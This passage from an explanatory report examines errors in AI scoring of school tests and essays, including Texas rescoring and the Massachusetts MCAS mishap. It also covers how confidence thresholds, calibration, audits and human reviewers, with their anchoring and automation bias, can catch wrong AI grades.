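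Many students are near a cut-off. Northside, a large district in San Antonio, told KSAT that the automatic process affected 23% of its reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The district then used its own modelling to choose another 60 tests from one campus, and three of those students moved up a level. Somerset, a smaller district nearby, found that the state had already rescored most of the answers its schools had flagged. It sent in four more tests, and three went up.

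Automatic rescoring didn't reduce the number of requests. Some district officials said it freed up money, which they spent on requests for other students. One explained that since the state now covered students who were one point short, the district had requested rescoring for those who were two points short. A district trying to improve its rating will probably keep requesting rescoring for students just outside the range the state covers.

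A new test, the Student Success Tool, will replace STAAR in 2027–28. According to the Region 4 Education Service Center's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026), results will be due within two business days, and written answers will still have an automatic rescore. That leaves people very little time to read answers, but students will do the written part of the end-of-year test in the first half of April, which may let scorers start earlier.

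### An error that a human check missed

In 2025 Massachusetts found that its scoring engine had given wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. As Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent looked at three of the essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

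The state education department attributed the errors to a temporary technical issue. Its contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the department said the problem was resolved in early August. The errors were spread over 145 districts, an average of about ten essays in each, so many schools probably had too few to notice a pattern.

According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, the scoring engine gives essays their first score in grades 3 to 8, and trained people also score 10% of them. In grade 10, both the engine and a person score every essay. If the engine can't score an essay, a person does.

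A random 10% of the affected essays would have been about 140, so people should have scored many of them and disagreed with the engine. Yet the teacher in Lowell was the one who reported the problem. Neither the department's statement nor the article explains why.

The most likely reason is that such checks measure average agreement. If people checked about 75,000 essays, 140 bad scores would lower the agreement rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a small change when the engine and people often differ by a point on an essay's score anyway. Or the fault may have arisen outside the part of the process that the check covered, for example when scores moved between computer systems. The human scorers could then have been comparing their scores with correct ones.

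If the first explanation is right, the state could fix the problem without paying for more human scoring. It could investigate each large gap, such as a zero from the engine and a six from a person, on the day it appears. The assistant superintendent suggested instead that 10% human scoring may not be enough for high-stakes results. Doubling the sample would find more of the bad scores, but if the department still looked only at average agreement, it would see the same small dip.

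Massachusetts tested its scoring engine carefully before relying on it. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) told its board that the engine agreed very closely with expert human scorers in a first pilot, and that an expanded study then rescored close to 400,000 answers. This testing gave little protection against a technical fault years later.

The correction also depended on lucky timing. Schools had a limited period to report problems with preliminary results. The Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education says in a reporting schedule, apparently for 2025, that it won't review discrepancies reported after 11 August. Families usually get the full score reports in the fall. A parent who saw a zero on her child's report and knew he could write would have been too late, so school staff had to catch the error by comparing essays with scores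 in the middle of the summer.

### Who notices, who pays and what happens in the meantime

Correcting a score after release depends on someone being able to see the work. After the first round of engine scoring in December 2023, Texas kept the test questions secret so that it could reuse them. The Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024) offered district testing coordinators an appointment to view essays, but only those with a score of zero, and scoring questions and rescore requests would not be discussed there. A district would struggle to make a good case for rescoring an essay it wasn't allowed to read. Review before release avoids this problem because the testing agency already has the essay and the rubric.

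The two approaches also differ in who pays. The state pays for human scoring before release, but a district that requests a rescore afterwards pays $50 if the score doesn't rise. In 2026, about 51,000 requests brought no increase, which comes to roughly $2.6 million. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 tests and 34% of the scores rose, so its share would be about $168,000. White called it frustrating that school administrators must spend time and money on this.

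The $50 fee is high compared with the cost of scoring an essay originally. The extra $15 million to $20 million would come to $2 to $3 for each of the roughly 7 million reading answers that only the engine scored in spring 2024. The real figure would be lower because the engine also scores other subjects. Handling single requests no doubt costs more than scoring in bulk, but the fee probably also keeps the number of requests down.

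A student's chance of a correction after release depends partly on where she lives. The principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas said that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on rescoring. His students' work was rescored because the district took on that risk. North East, another San Antonio district, examined several students' scores but requested no rescoring because it judged that this wouldn't help its scores or its campus ratings. The tenth that people score before release avoids this bias because it is chosen at random, regardless of a district's budget or rating.

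Rescore requests reveal only some errors. Nobody asks for a rescore of an essay that got too many points, and the state wouldn't lower the score if they did. A district also has little reason to pay for a rescore when a student is in the middle of a performance level. Even if her score is three points too low, correcting it wouldn't change her level or the school's rating. But the low score could mislead a teacher who uses it to decide what the student needs to work on.

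Errors in the scoring rules are also hard to find one request at a time. In 2026 the agency's own annual review, which districts did not have to request or pay for, gave extra credit to about 27,200 students, twice as many as gained credit through requests. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that the credit was for answers of a word, a number or a short phrase, which the engine never scores. The original rules had been too strict, and an official gave the example of accepting "ferst" where the correct answer was "first". A student who lost a point this way would probably never have known, but experts reading the answers to one question could see that the rule was wrong and correct the score of every student it had affected.

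That review was thorough, but it came after Texas had published preliminary school ratings on 14 August. The agency announced the new scores in early September, and nine campuses and five districts got a better rating as a result. A Galveston middle school had been publicly graded a D for about three weeks before its score rose six points to 75. In 2026, by contrast, the rescores on request came before the ratings did. Dallas estimates that these and the automatic rescores together raised five of its campuses by a letter grade before the public saw any rating.

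Students can't always wait for a corrected score. Rescore results arrive weeks after the school year ends, and until then a student who appears to have failed may expect to take a remedial class. In 2025 Dallas submitted tests from 59 students at Thomas Jefferson for rescoring, and 22 tests received higher scores. Seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing it, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English the next year. One could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room in her schedule for an additional advanced class. The school could still change timetables over the summer, but some students who had earned one of the medals the principal bought for meeting STAAR goals didn't get it.

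## Which outputs should be sent to a person?

A teacher who can't check every score can still check the ones the software has most likely got wrong. In selective grading, the software gives each score a confidence value, releases the scores whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. Texas uses this method to choose some of the test answers that people score. The method saves time only if the confidence values separate right scores from wrong ones, and in recent experiments they have done so only moderately well.

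### From a score to a deferral

*CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades short exam answers selectively. It starts by computing how likely its language model is to give each possible grade. Suppose a question is worth two points, and the probabilities are 90% for a 2, 8% for a 1 and 2% for a 0. The system proposes a 2 with 90% confidence.

That confidence might be far too high. Confidence values are calibrated when they match how often the model is right, so that about 90 out of 100 grades with a confidence of 90% are correct. To test this, a school needs answers that people have already marked. It sorts the model's grades into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of grades that are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

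$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of grades and *n_b* is the number in bin *b*. An ECE of 0.10 means the confidence values are off by 10 percentage points on average.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct them. It recalculates the probability of each grade *g* using a single number *T*, the temperature:

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

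In this formula, *z* is the logarithm of the model's original probability for a grade, and the sum covers all possible grades. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With *T* = 2, the probabilities in the example become 69%, 21% and 10%, so the proposed grade is still a 2, but the confidence in it is much lower. CHiL(L)Grader tries many temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest ECE on the human-marked answers.

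For deferral to work, a model's confidence has to be well calibrated and also higher for right grades than for wrong ones. A model that grades 70% of answers correctly and gives every grade a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but the teacher can't use those values to decide which answers to check.

Finally, the school decides what error rate it can accept among the released scores and sets the threshold at the lowest value that meets this target on the human-marked answers. A higher threshold would also meet the target, but people would have to mark more answers.

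### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, the share of answers that the machine decides alone, and usually lowers the error rate on those answers. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on about 4,100 answers to science questions in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to judge whether each answer was correct. It agreed with the human markers on 70.4% of answers. When they set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, agreement on the rest rose to about 90%.

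The table applies these results to 1,000 answers. The last row is an illustration that assumes the model is right on 95% of its 300 most confident answers.

| | Answers a person reviews | Scores released unreviewed | Wrong scores released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 1,000 | 296 |
| Lower threshold | 400 | 600 | 60 |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 300 | 15 |

If reviewers correct every error they see, the first 400 reviews remove 236 errors, or 59 per 100 reviews. The next 300 remove only 45, or 15 per 100. Under the cost rule for review, the extra reviews could easily be worth the time for a final exam but not for a practice quiz.

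Even at the lower threshold, one in ten scores released without human review is wrong, so a student with ten such scores would have one wrong score on average.

### How much CHiL(L)Grader can grade alone

In Raikote and colleagues' detailed results, CHiL(L)Grader reached a QWK of at least 0.80 on only two of three datasets, and never when it scored more than about 45% of responses automatically. They claim more in their abstract, where they say the system scores 35–65% of responses automatically at that QWK across the three datasets.

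| Answers | Coverage | QWK on released answers | QWK on deferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data mining, master's course | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |
| Engineering, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| School science, best batch | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| School science, worst batch | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |

The 35–65% range is partly a design choice, because it is also the coverage the researchers considered practical when they chose a threshold. A school shouldn't read it as a forecast of how much marking it could hand over.

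The data mining result is the most encouraging. The QWK gap of 0.347 between released and deferred answers comes from this dataset alone. The average error was about 2.2 points on deferred answers, compared with 0.7 on released ones. The system had graded 69 of the 85 deferred answers wrongly, so most of the answers it sent to people needed their attention.

However, the test had only 131 answers, and the system released 46 of them. Five of those 46 grades were more than one point off, on scales with a maximum of 5, 8 or 10 points. The researchers also compared two thresholds on these same answers before choosing one, so the result may be slightly too favorable. The other threshold would have released only 17.6% of the answers, with a QWK of 0.916.

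After each batch, CHiL(L)Grader retrains its model on the grades that people corrected. Raikote and colleagues simulated these corrections with stored human grades, so no teacher had to find an error. Retraining changed how many answers the system released at the same threshold. At 0.4, it released 97.7% of the first batch of data mining answers but only 35.1% of the next. A school using such a system needs to recheck the threshold whenever the model changes.

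### Choosing a confidence measure

Some ways of getting a confidence value are simpler than computing the probability of every grade. A teacher can ask the model how confident it is, or have it grade the same answer several times and count how often the results agree. Software can also read the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the word it used for its verdict, such as "yes" or "no".

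*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared these three measures on seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models judged whether answers met a rubric item, across one set of long chemistry answers and two sets of short science answers. Asking the model for its confidence gave the best-calibrated values. Grading each answer five times gave worse-calibrated values, even though it took five times as much computation.

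Cong and colleagues found a different order. After they had recalibrated each measure on about 450 human-marked answers, repeated grading had the lowest ECE.

| Measure | ECE, raw values, seven models | ECE after recalibration, one model | Largest gap in any bin after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.166 | 0.051 | 0.259 |
| Repeated grading | 0.229 | 0.029 | 0.279 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.096 | 0.221 |
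| Combined measure | | 0.044 | 0.100 |

The results don't really conflict, because recalibration removes most of a measure's general overconfidence, which is what made repeated grading look bad in the raw comparison. A teacher with no marked answers should probably just ask the model how confident it is. A school with a few hundred marked answers can recalibrate, which makes the choice of raw measure less important. Token probability did worst in both studies. Cong and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has already committed to a verdict before it writes the word, so the probability mostly reflects that commitment.

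Repeated grading was off by only about 3 percentage points on average, but the last column shows that it was off by 28 in one range of confidence. If the threshold falls in that range, the school will release many more errors than it expects or defer many more answers than it needs to.

The combined measure, which adds information about the answers themselves, was the best at picking out reliable scores, and the 90% accuracy in the 1,000-answer example depends on it. Cong and colleagues grouped human-marked answers with similar meanings and checked whether people had given the answers in each group the same mark. If the marks were mixed, the measure treated new answers close to that group as uncertain, however confident the model was. The system can therefore flag answers that are hard for anyone to mark, but people have to mark a sample first.

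Raw confidence values also cluster near the top of the scale. In the study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, 86% of the confidence values obtained by asking the model or from token probability were above 0.8, although the models were right only about three quarters of the time. A teacher who set the threshold at 0.8, thinking it strict, would send very few outputs to a person.

Agreement across repeated gradings is also weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seems. All five attempts agreed in 89.5% of cases. Since about a quarter of the verdicts were wrong and only about a tenth had any disagreement, roughly 15 in every 100 verdicts must have been both unanimous and wrong.

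With raw values, the best combination of model and measure covered only 19.5% of answers when at most 5% of released verdicts could be wrong. These were open models that a university could run itself, and the strongest commercial models may well do better. But before a school trusts any estimate of time saved, it should ask what share of answers the system can cover at an error rate the school can accept.

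A system can also defer to a person when two markers disagree. *Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) describes a grader for primary school mathematics in which a language model marks each answer twice and the system compares the results criterion by criterion. The researchers compared criteria because they had watched two teachers take off one mark for different reasons, which a comparison of totals would have missed. When the two markings differ on any criterion, another step decides between them, and a final step labels the grade as high or low confidence. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, an education company.

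### Mistakes that the threshold misses

Confidence values are least useful for finding mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the rubric is wrong, a model that follows it will give the wrong mark with high confidence on every answer the fault affects. When Uma and colleagues traced their system's errors, they attributed 37% to rubrics that didn't suit the question and another 26% to gaps in the marking guidelines. Marking each answer twice doesn't reliably catch such errors, because both markings can rely on the same faulty rubric or guidelines.

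Instructions can have the same effect. The strict prompt that Sapkota and Murshed tested increased the error in exam totals by about 3 to 5 points for all six model configurations. Because a fault like this affects most of the class, a threshold would not isolate it.

Software that grades handwritten work can make transcription errors before it begins grading. Yu, Liu and colleagues tested one such system on calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine (*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, 2026). A language model transcribed each solution, and then a model, usually the same one, graded the transcription. Independent reviewers checked 3,851 responses. They found problems in 12.4% of the transcriptions and judged 10.7% of the AI's evaluations incorrect.

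Some transcription errors are almost impossible for the grading model to detect. Occasionally the software corrected a student's mistake while copying it out, and when an answer box was blank it sometimes invented a whole solution. The grading model then receives a clean, correct answer, so its confidence is likely to be high. Grading that transcription five times would probably give the same wrong score each time. The transcription needs a separate check, and a reviewer needs to see the student's page as well as the typed version.

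The Irvine reviewers also found that the system took too many marks off valid methods that weren't in the rubric and gave too many to answers that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning. The model's confidence can be high for either kind of answer.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic rule for when the system should defer to a person. They flagged an answer if the final result was correct but the score was below full marks, or if exactly one of three grading attempts gave full marks. These checks are sensible, and the first could catch a confident mistake, but they mainly protect students from scores that are too low. Neither would flag a wrong argument that gets full marks on every attempt. In this trial, teaching assistants' scores remained official, and the quizzes counted for only about 10% of the course grade.

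New kinds of answer are a problem because a school calibrates the system on old ones. In the worst batch of school science answers in the CHiL(L)Grader study, all the questions were new to the model. The system still released 43% of the answers. Its agreement with human graders (QWK) was 0.410 on those answers and 0.327 on the ones it deferred, so the threshold barely separated good grades from bad ones. A teacher looking only at the confidence values and the coverage would not have noticed the problem.

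A model can also be well calibrated across a whole class but poorly calibrated for some students. Suppose it gives 1,000 scores, each with 90% confidence. Of these, 900 belong to students writing in their first language, and the model is right on 92% of them. The other 100 belong to students who are still learning the language, and the model is right on 72%. In total, 828 + 72 = 900 scores are correct, which matches the 90% confidence. But the language learners get wrong scores three and a half times as often, and a threshold of 85% would release all of those wrong scores without review.

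The confidence studies discussed here don't report calibration by students' language or background, so it is unclear how common this is. A school with enough human-marked answers from each group can check for it by calculating accuracy separately for each group.

### Auditing the scores that nobody deferred

The threshold sends people only low-confidence answers, so they never see high-confidence mistakes. Auditing a random sample of the released scores would fix this. The random tenth of answers that people score in Texas serves the same purpose.

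The size of the audit depends on how rare an error the school wants to find. The calculation is the same as for a trial batch, with *n* as the number of scores audited. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1% of released scores, the chance of seeing none, 0.99 to the power *n*, must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the school needs to audit 299 scores, or about 300. Dividing 3 by the error rate approximates this number, and gives 3,000 for an error that affects 0.1% of scores.

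This assumes that the auditor recognises the error when she sees it. If she does so only 70% of the time, she needs about 430 scores for the same chance of finding it. To find an error that affects 1% of a particular group's scores, she needs about 300 scores from that group. If the group makes up a tenth of the students, a simple random sample would need to be ten times as large, so sampling the group directly takes much less work.

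An audit this large is easy for a state but a lot of work for a teacher. In the 1,000-answer example, the lower threshold releases 600 scores. If 1% were wrong, there would be six errors, and she would have to audit about 235 scores to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. (The number is below 299 because she is checking a large part of a small batch.) Added to the 400 deferred answers, the audit would increase her work by more than half. Teachers who use the same software and rubric could share the work by each auditing a few scores and pooling the results.

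The threshold also depends on the audit. After each round of retraining, CHiL(L)Grader needs the correct grades for the answers it has released to recalibrate its confidence values. Raikote and colleagues used stored grades in their experiment. In a live exam, nobody would have marked the released answers, so a school would need the audit just to keep the confidence values accurate.

### Confidence or consequence

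A school can also choose answers for review by what would happen if the score were wrong. For example, it can review answers from students whose totals are near the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, a small error matters much more to a student with 49 than to one with 75, even if the model was more confident about the first student's score.

The larger the machine's errors usually are, the wider the range of totals around the pass mark that a person should review. Suppose the machine's totals are right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. Only about 2% of students whose totals are 6 points from the pass mark would be on the wrong side of it, so reviewing all totals within 6 points would catch most of the mistakes that change a result. The school should review totals on both sides of the mark, whereas Texas automatically rescores only those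 just below it.

Rereading only the exams near the pass mark works badly when the machine is inaccurate. In Sapkota and Murshed's exam, even the most accurate configuration had a root-mean-square error of nearly 11 points on the total. A band extending two such errors on either side of the pass mark would be more than 40 points wide, but the human totals spanned only about 30. If the pass mark were near the middle of that range, the teacher would have to reread nearly every exam. She would do better to fix the prompt or mark the exam herself.

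Review by consequence is better for a test with one important cut-off and reasonably accurate scores. It needs no confidence value, so it also suits a school that has no marked answers to calibrate one. Review by confidence is better for practice work, where an error does about the same harm at any score, and when there are many cut-offs. If letter grades change every 10 points, every total is within 5 points of a boundary, so a rule that selects totals within 6 points of a boundary would select everyone.

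A school can't tell which totals are near the pass mark until every question has a score. In an exam with many questions, it therefore makes sense to send low-confidence answers to a person during marking, then have someone reread the papers with totals near the pass mark. Neither check would reliably catch a large error made with high confidence, such as a zero for an essay that deserved full marks, because the error can move the student's total far from the pass mark. Sending every zero on a non-blank answer to a person would catch that mistaken zero.

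When a teacher has time for only some of these reviews, she can rank them with the cost rule, taking the chance of an error from the model's confidence. Suppose the model has 95% confidence in a score that decides a student's placement, and an error would do 400 units of harm. It has 60% confidence in a practice score, and an error there would do 5 units. The expected harm is 0.05 × 400 = 20 for the placement score and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for the practice score, so she should check the placement score first even though the model is much more confident in it. This calculation needs calibrated confidence values. If the model is actually right on 99.8% of the scores it gives 95% confidence, the expected harm of the placement score falls to 0.8, and she should check the practice score first.

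Sapkota and Murshed propose a review queue that would rank flagged answers by the severity of the problem, the effect on the score and the model's confidence. A language model would flag answers by comparing small random groups of graded answers and looking for similar reasoning that had received different scores. This might catch some errors that a confidence value misses, but Sapkota and Murshed haven't tested the queue yet.

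## Do reviewers catch the errors they are shown?

Sending a doubtful score to a teacher helps only if she notices when it is wrong. In experiments, reviewers catch some errors but miss many others, even when the screen shows everything they need to find them.

One reason is anchoring, in which seeing a suggested value pulls a person's own judgement towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the listed prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the agents largely denied it. A school therefore can't learn much by asking its teachers whether the AI's score swayed them.

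### A wrong mark with the evidence beside it

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in her own subject, a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the answer's five parts were right. About half read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithmic grading system had.

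The mark was always 5, which was wrong by three points. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five parts were right, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The teacher then entered the mark she thought the exercise deserved, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
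|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh: 5 instead of 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient: 5 instead of 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was harsh, the remaining gap was larger if teachers thought the mark came from an AI than if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subjects and counties, the difference is 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the colleague label. The raw averages differ by only 0.2 points, or about 14%, so the headline 22% depends somewhat on the adjustment.

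The label made no significant difference when the mark was lenient. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

Teachers left much of the error in place in both versions, whichever label they saw. In the harsh version, an average of 46% of the three-point error remained when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 53% when it was labelled as an AI's. In the lenient version, the shares were about 64% and 60%, respectively. These teachers had the right answer in front of them and only had to count the parts marked correct.

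The suggested 5 may not explain all of that. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show what they would have given without one. Some might have thought four parts out of five deserved a 7, or been reluctant to give any student a 2.

AI graders marking too harshly is a realistic worry. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two computer science exams, documents what it calls an under-grading collapse, in which the model marks down students who attempted the work in good faith. According to the study, a test with a single prompt can't reveal the problem. The University of Cambridge reports that when a human marker gives an essay 75, a solid first, every AI system in its study gives it several points less on average. A strict prompt had a similar effect in Sapkota and Murshed's mathematics exam.

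### Which teachers deferred to the AI

In the harsh version, the AI label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those who rated their technological literacy highly. The effect was small and not significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. A school shouldn't choose reviewers by age on this evidence, or assume that the teachers most confident with technology will check most carefully.

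These teachers had doubts about AI grading, but they still left much of the error in place when shown a wrong mark. On a scale from −5 to 5, their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.0, and their average rating of its ethical acceptability was −1.3.

After entering a mark, each teacher rated the colleague or AI on qualities such as ability and responsibility. In a statistical analysis of the harsh version, ratings of ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and ratings of responsibility for about 47%. The two shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because the ratings came after the marks. A teacher who kept the 5 might have rated the grader as able to justify her decision. Their paper is also inconsistent about the ratings. In one passage, teachers rate the human grader as more able in both versions, but in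 another, the AI label goes with higher ratings of ability in the harsh version.

The experiment was also very different from normal marking. Each teacher judged one exercise in a survey of about seven minutes, with no real student and no deadline. The sample was somewhat older and more highly educated than Greek teachers in general. Teachers might well rely on the AI more if they had 100 essays still to read and no list of right and wrong parts. But a teacher who knows the student and has to explain the mark to him might take more care than a survey volunteer.

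### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Radiologists made nearly the opposite mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The 227 radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition and sometimes without. The researchers compared their diagnoses with the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

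The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing the AI's estimates reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by about 18%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

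To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's evidence with her own:

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{AI evidence} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

The log-odds of a condition are the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who weighed the AI's assessment and their own correctly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for themselves.

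Suppose a radiologist is 50% confident in a diagnosis after her own reading, and the AI provides independent evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. Giving that evidence full weight would raise her confidence to 90%, but a weight of 0.26 would raise it to only about 64%.

The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If an ambiguous shadow leads a radiologist to suspect a disease and also raises the AI's estimate, that estimate adds little, yet the radiologists counted it as new evidence. A teacher could easily make the same mistake with a language model that scores the same essay. If a clumsy sentence makes the teacher doubt that a student understood the point and also lowers the model's score, the low score adds little support for that doubt.

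Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking whether statements were true similarly underused AI, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Participants also put in less effort when the AI's confidence was high. So seeing an AI's verdict can make a reviewer check less carefully, even if she gives that verdict too little weight.

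### Is this automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. The Greek teachers' response to harsh marks fits that description, but the radiologists' behaviour mostly doesn't. However, the Greek experiment compared two labels on the same wrong advice, while the radiology one measured how much weight people give to advice that is usually good. A reviewer can both keep wrong marks and change right ones, so a review step depends on whether she can tell right marks from wrong ones.

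Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, studied a question close to this one. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Each person judged 20 responses in each condition, including a comparison condition with no AI verdict. The AI was wrong about four of the 20. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. In the rows without AI, they couldn't see its answer, so any agreement came from their own judgement.

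| | AI right | AI wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI shown | 75% | 52% | 23 points |
| Tutors, AI verdict | 79% | 66% | 13 points |
| Tutors, AI verdict with written reasons | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Online participants, no AI shown | 78% | 54% | 24 points |
| Online participants, AI verdict | 87% | 76% | 11 points |
| Online participants, AI verdict with written reasons | 89% | 80% | 9 points |

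Seeing the verdict made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and made them worse at telling its mistakes from its correct answers. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from about 70% to 73% for tutors who saw the verdict with reasons, because the AI was right four times out of five. The result is bad for anyone relying on people to catch the AI's errors, even though more answers were correct overall.

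The tutors rejected more of the AI's wrong verdicts than the online participants did, but also more of its right ones. Neither group matched the AI's 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that these results call into question whether people are needed in such decisions at all. That conclusion would be premature for grading, because the task was a yes-or-no judgement about a few sentences and people spent only seconds on each. But the results do support dividing the work, so that the machine decides some cases and people judge others without seeing its verdict. The radiology and fact-checking experiments also support this. Such a division requires a reliable confidence value, and those from current grading models are only moderately reliable.

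Two registered trials may provide better evidence about teachers, because both include a group that marks without AI. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to recruit about 1,500 teachers and show them no suggestion, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a short explanation. The registry listed no results as of March 2026. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, planned a trial with 3,000 teachers, some of whom would use an AI assistant designed to be systematically harsh or systematically fair. That trial was due to run until July 2026, and the registry listed no results as of April 2026.

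### Marking before seeing the AI's score

A teacher who marks an essay before she sees the AI's score can't anchor on it. Human scorers in Texas work without seeing the engine's score, and Jisc's dual marking is a weaker version of this approach. Chen and colleagues' comparison group, which saw no verdict, agreed with the AI's mistakes less often, which gives the approach some support. None of these experiments directly tests it on teachers' grading.

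The teacher still has to decide what to do when the scores differ, and scoring the work first does not guarantee a good decision. In part of the radiology experiment, radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues pooled these results with those of a second group who also saw each patient with and without AI. The AI's estimates helped radiologists who had been uncertain but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

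A school could set a rule in advance that the teacher's mark stands if the two scores are within a point of each other. If they are further apart, she would reread the essay against the rubric, or a colleague would mark it. Averaging the scores is often wrong. If the teacher gives an 8 and the AI gives a 5 because it misread a paragraph, the average of 6.5 still includes half of the AI's error.

*Human or AI?* (2025) offers a little evidence that teachers don't much like compromises between human and AI scores. Teachers compared three unlabelled scores for each of ten samples of students' design work. Their favourite was the teaching assistant's score for six samples, the AI's for four and the hybrid for none.

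Marking work before seeing the AI's grade takes about as long as marking without AI, so a school that uses AI to save time will probably reserve this method for grades that affect later decisions. For other grades, it needs a way to improve ordinary review.

### Evidence, reasons and the cost of a click

Showing the evidence beside a score lets a reviewer check it much faster, as when a claim about the third paragraph appears next to that paragraph, but it does not ensure that errors are corrected. The Greek teachers had about the clearest evidence possible, and a large part of the error remained.

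The kind of evidence the reviewer sees also matters. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the AI's written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while highlighting the relevant words in the tutor's response had no significant effect. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both increased the time tutors spent on each judgement, from about six seconds with the verdict alone to about ten with written reasons and eleven with highlighting.

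Plausibly, an explanation works as an argument for the score, whereas a highlighted passage leaves the reviewer to form her own view. A grading screen could therefore show the student's words and the rubric first, and the model's explanation only if the teacher asks for it. That design is worth trying, but nobody has shown that it helps teachers catch more grading errors.

The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Some only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to type in the correct one. The second group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

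In many grading tools, a teacher can approve a score with one click, but to change it she has to choose a new number, rewrite the comment and perhaps explain why. The University of Kent post warns that requiring a written justification for rejection but only one click for approval encourages approval. If a school asks for a reason when a teacher overrides a score, it should also ask for one when she approves it. For instance, she could select the sentence in the essay that best supports the score on the most important criterion.

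Beck and colleagues' result supports making approval take as much effort as correction, but they didn't test requiring reviewers to give reasons for approval. A teacher with 60 essays could easily write "meets criteria" 60 times, which would add work without any checking. Having her type the score herself, whether or not she agrees with the AI, takes less work than writing reasons and removes at least part of the imbalance.

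### Time, training and rewards

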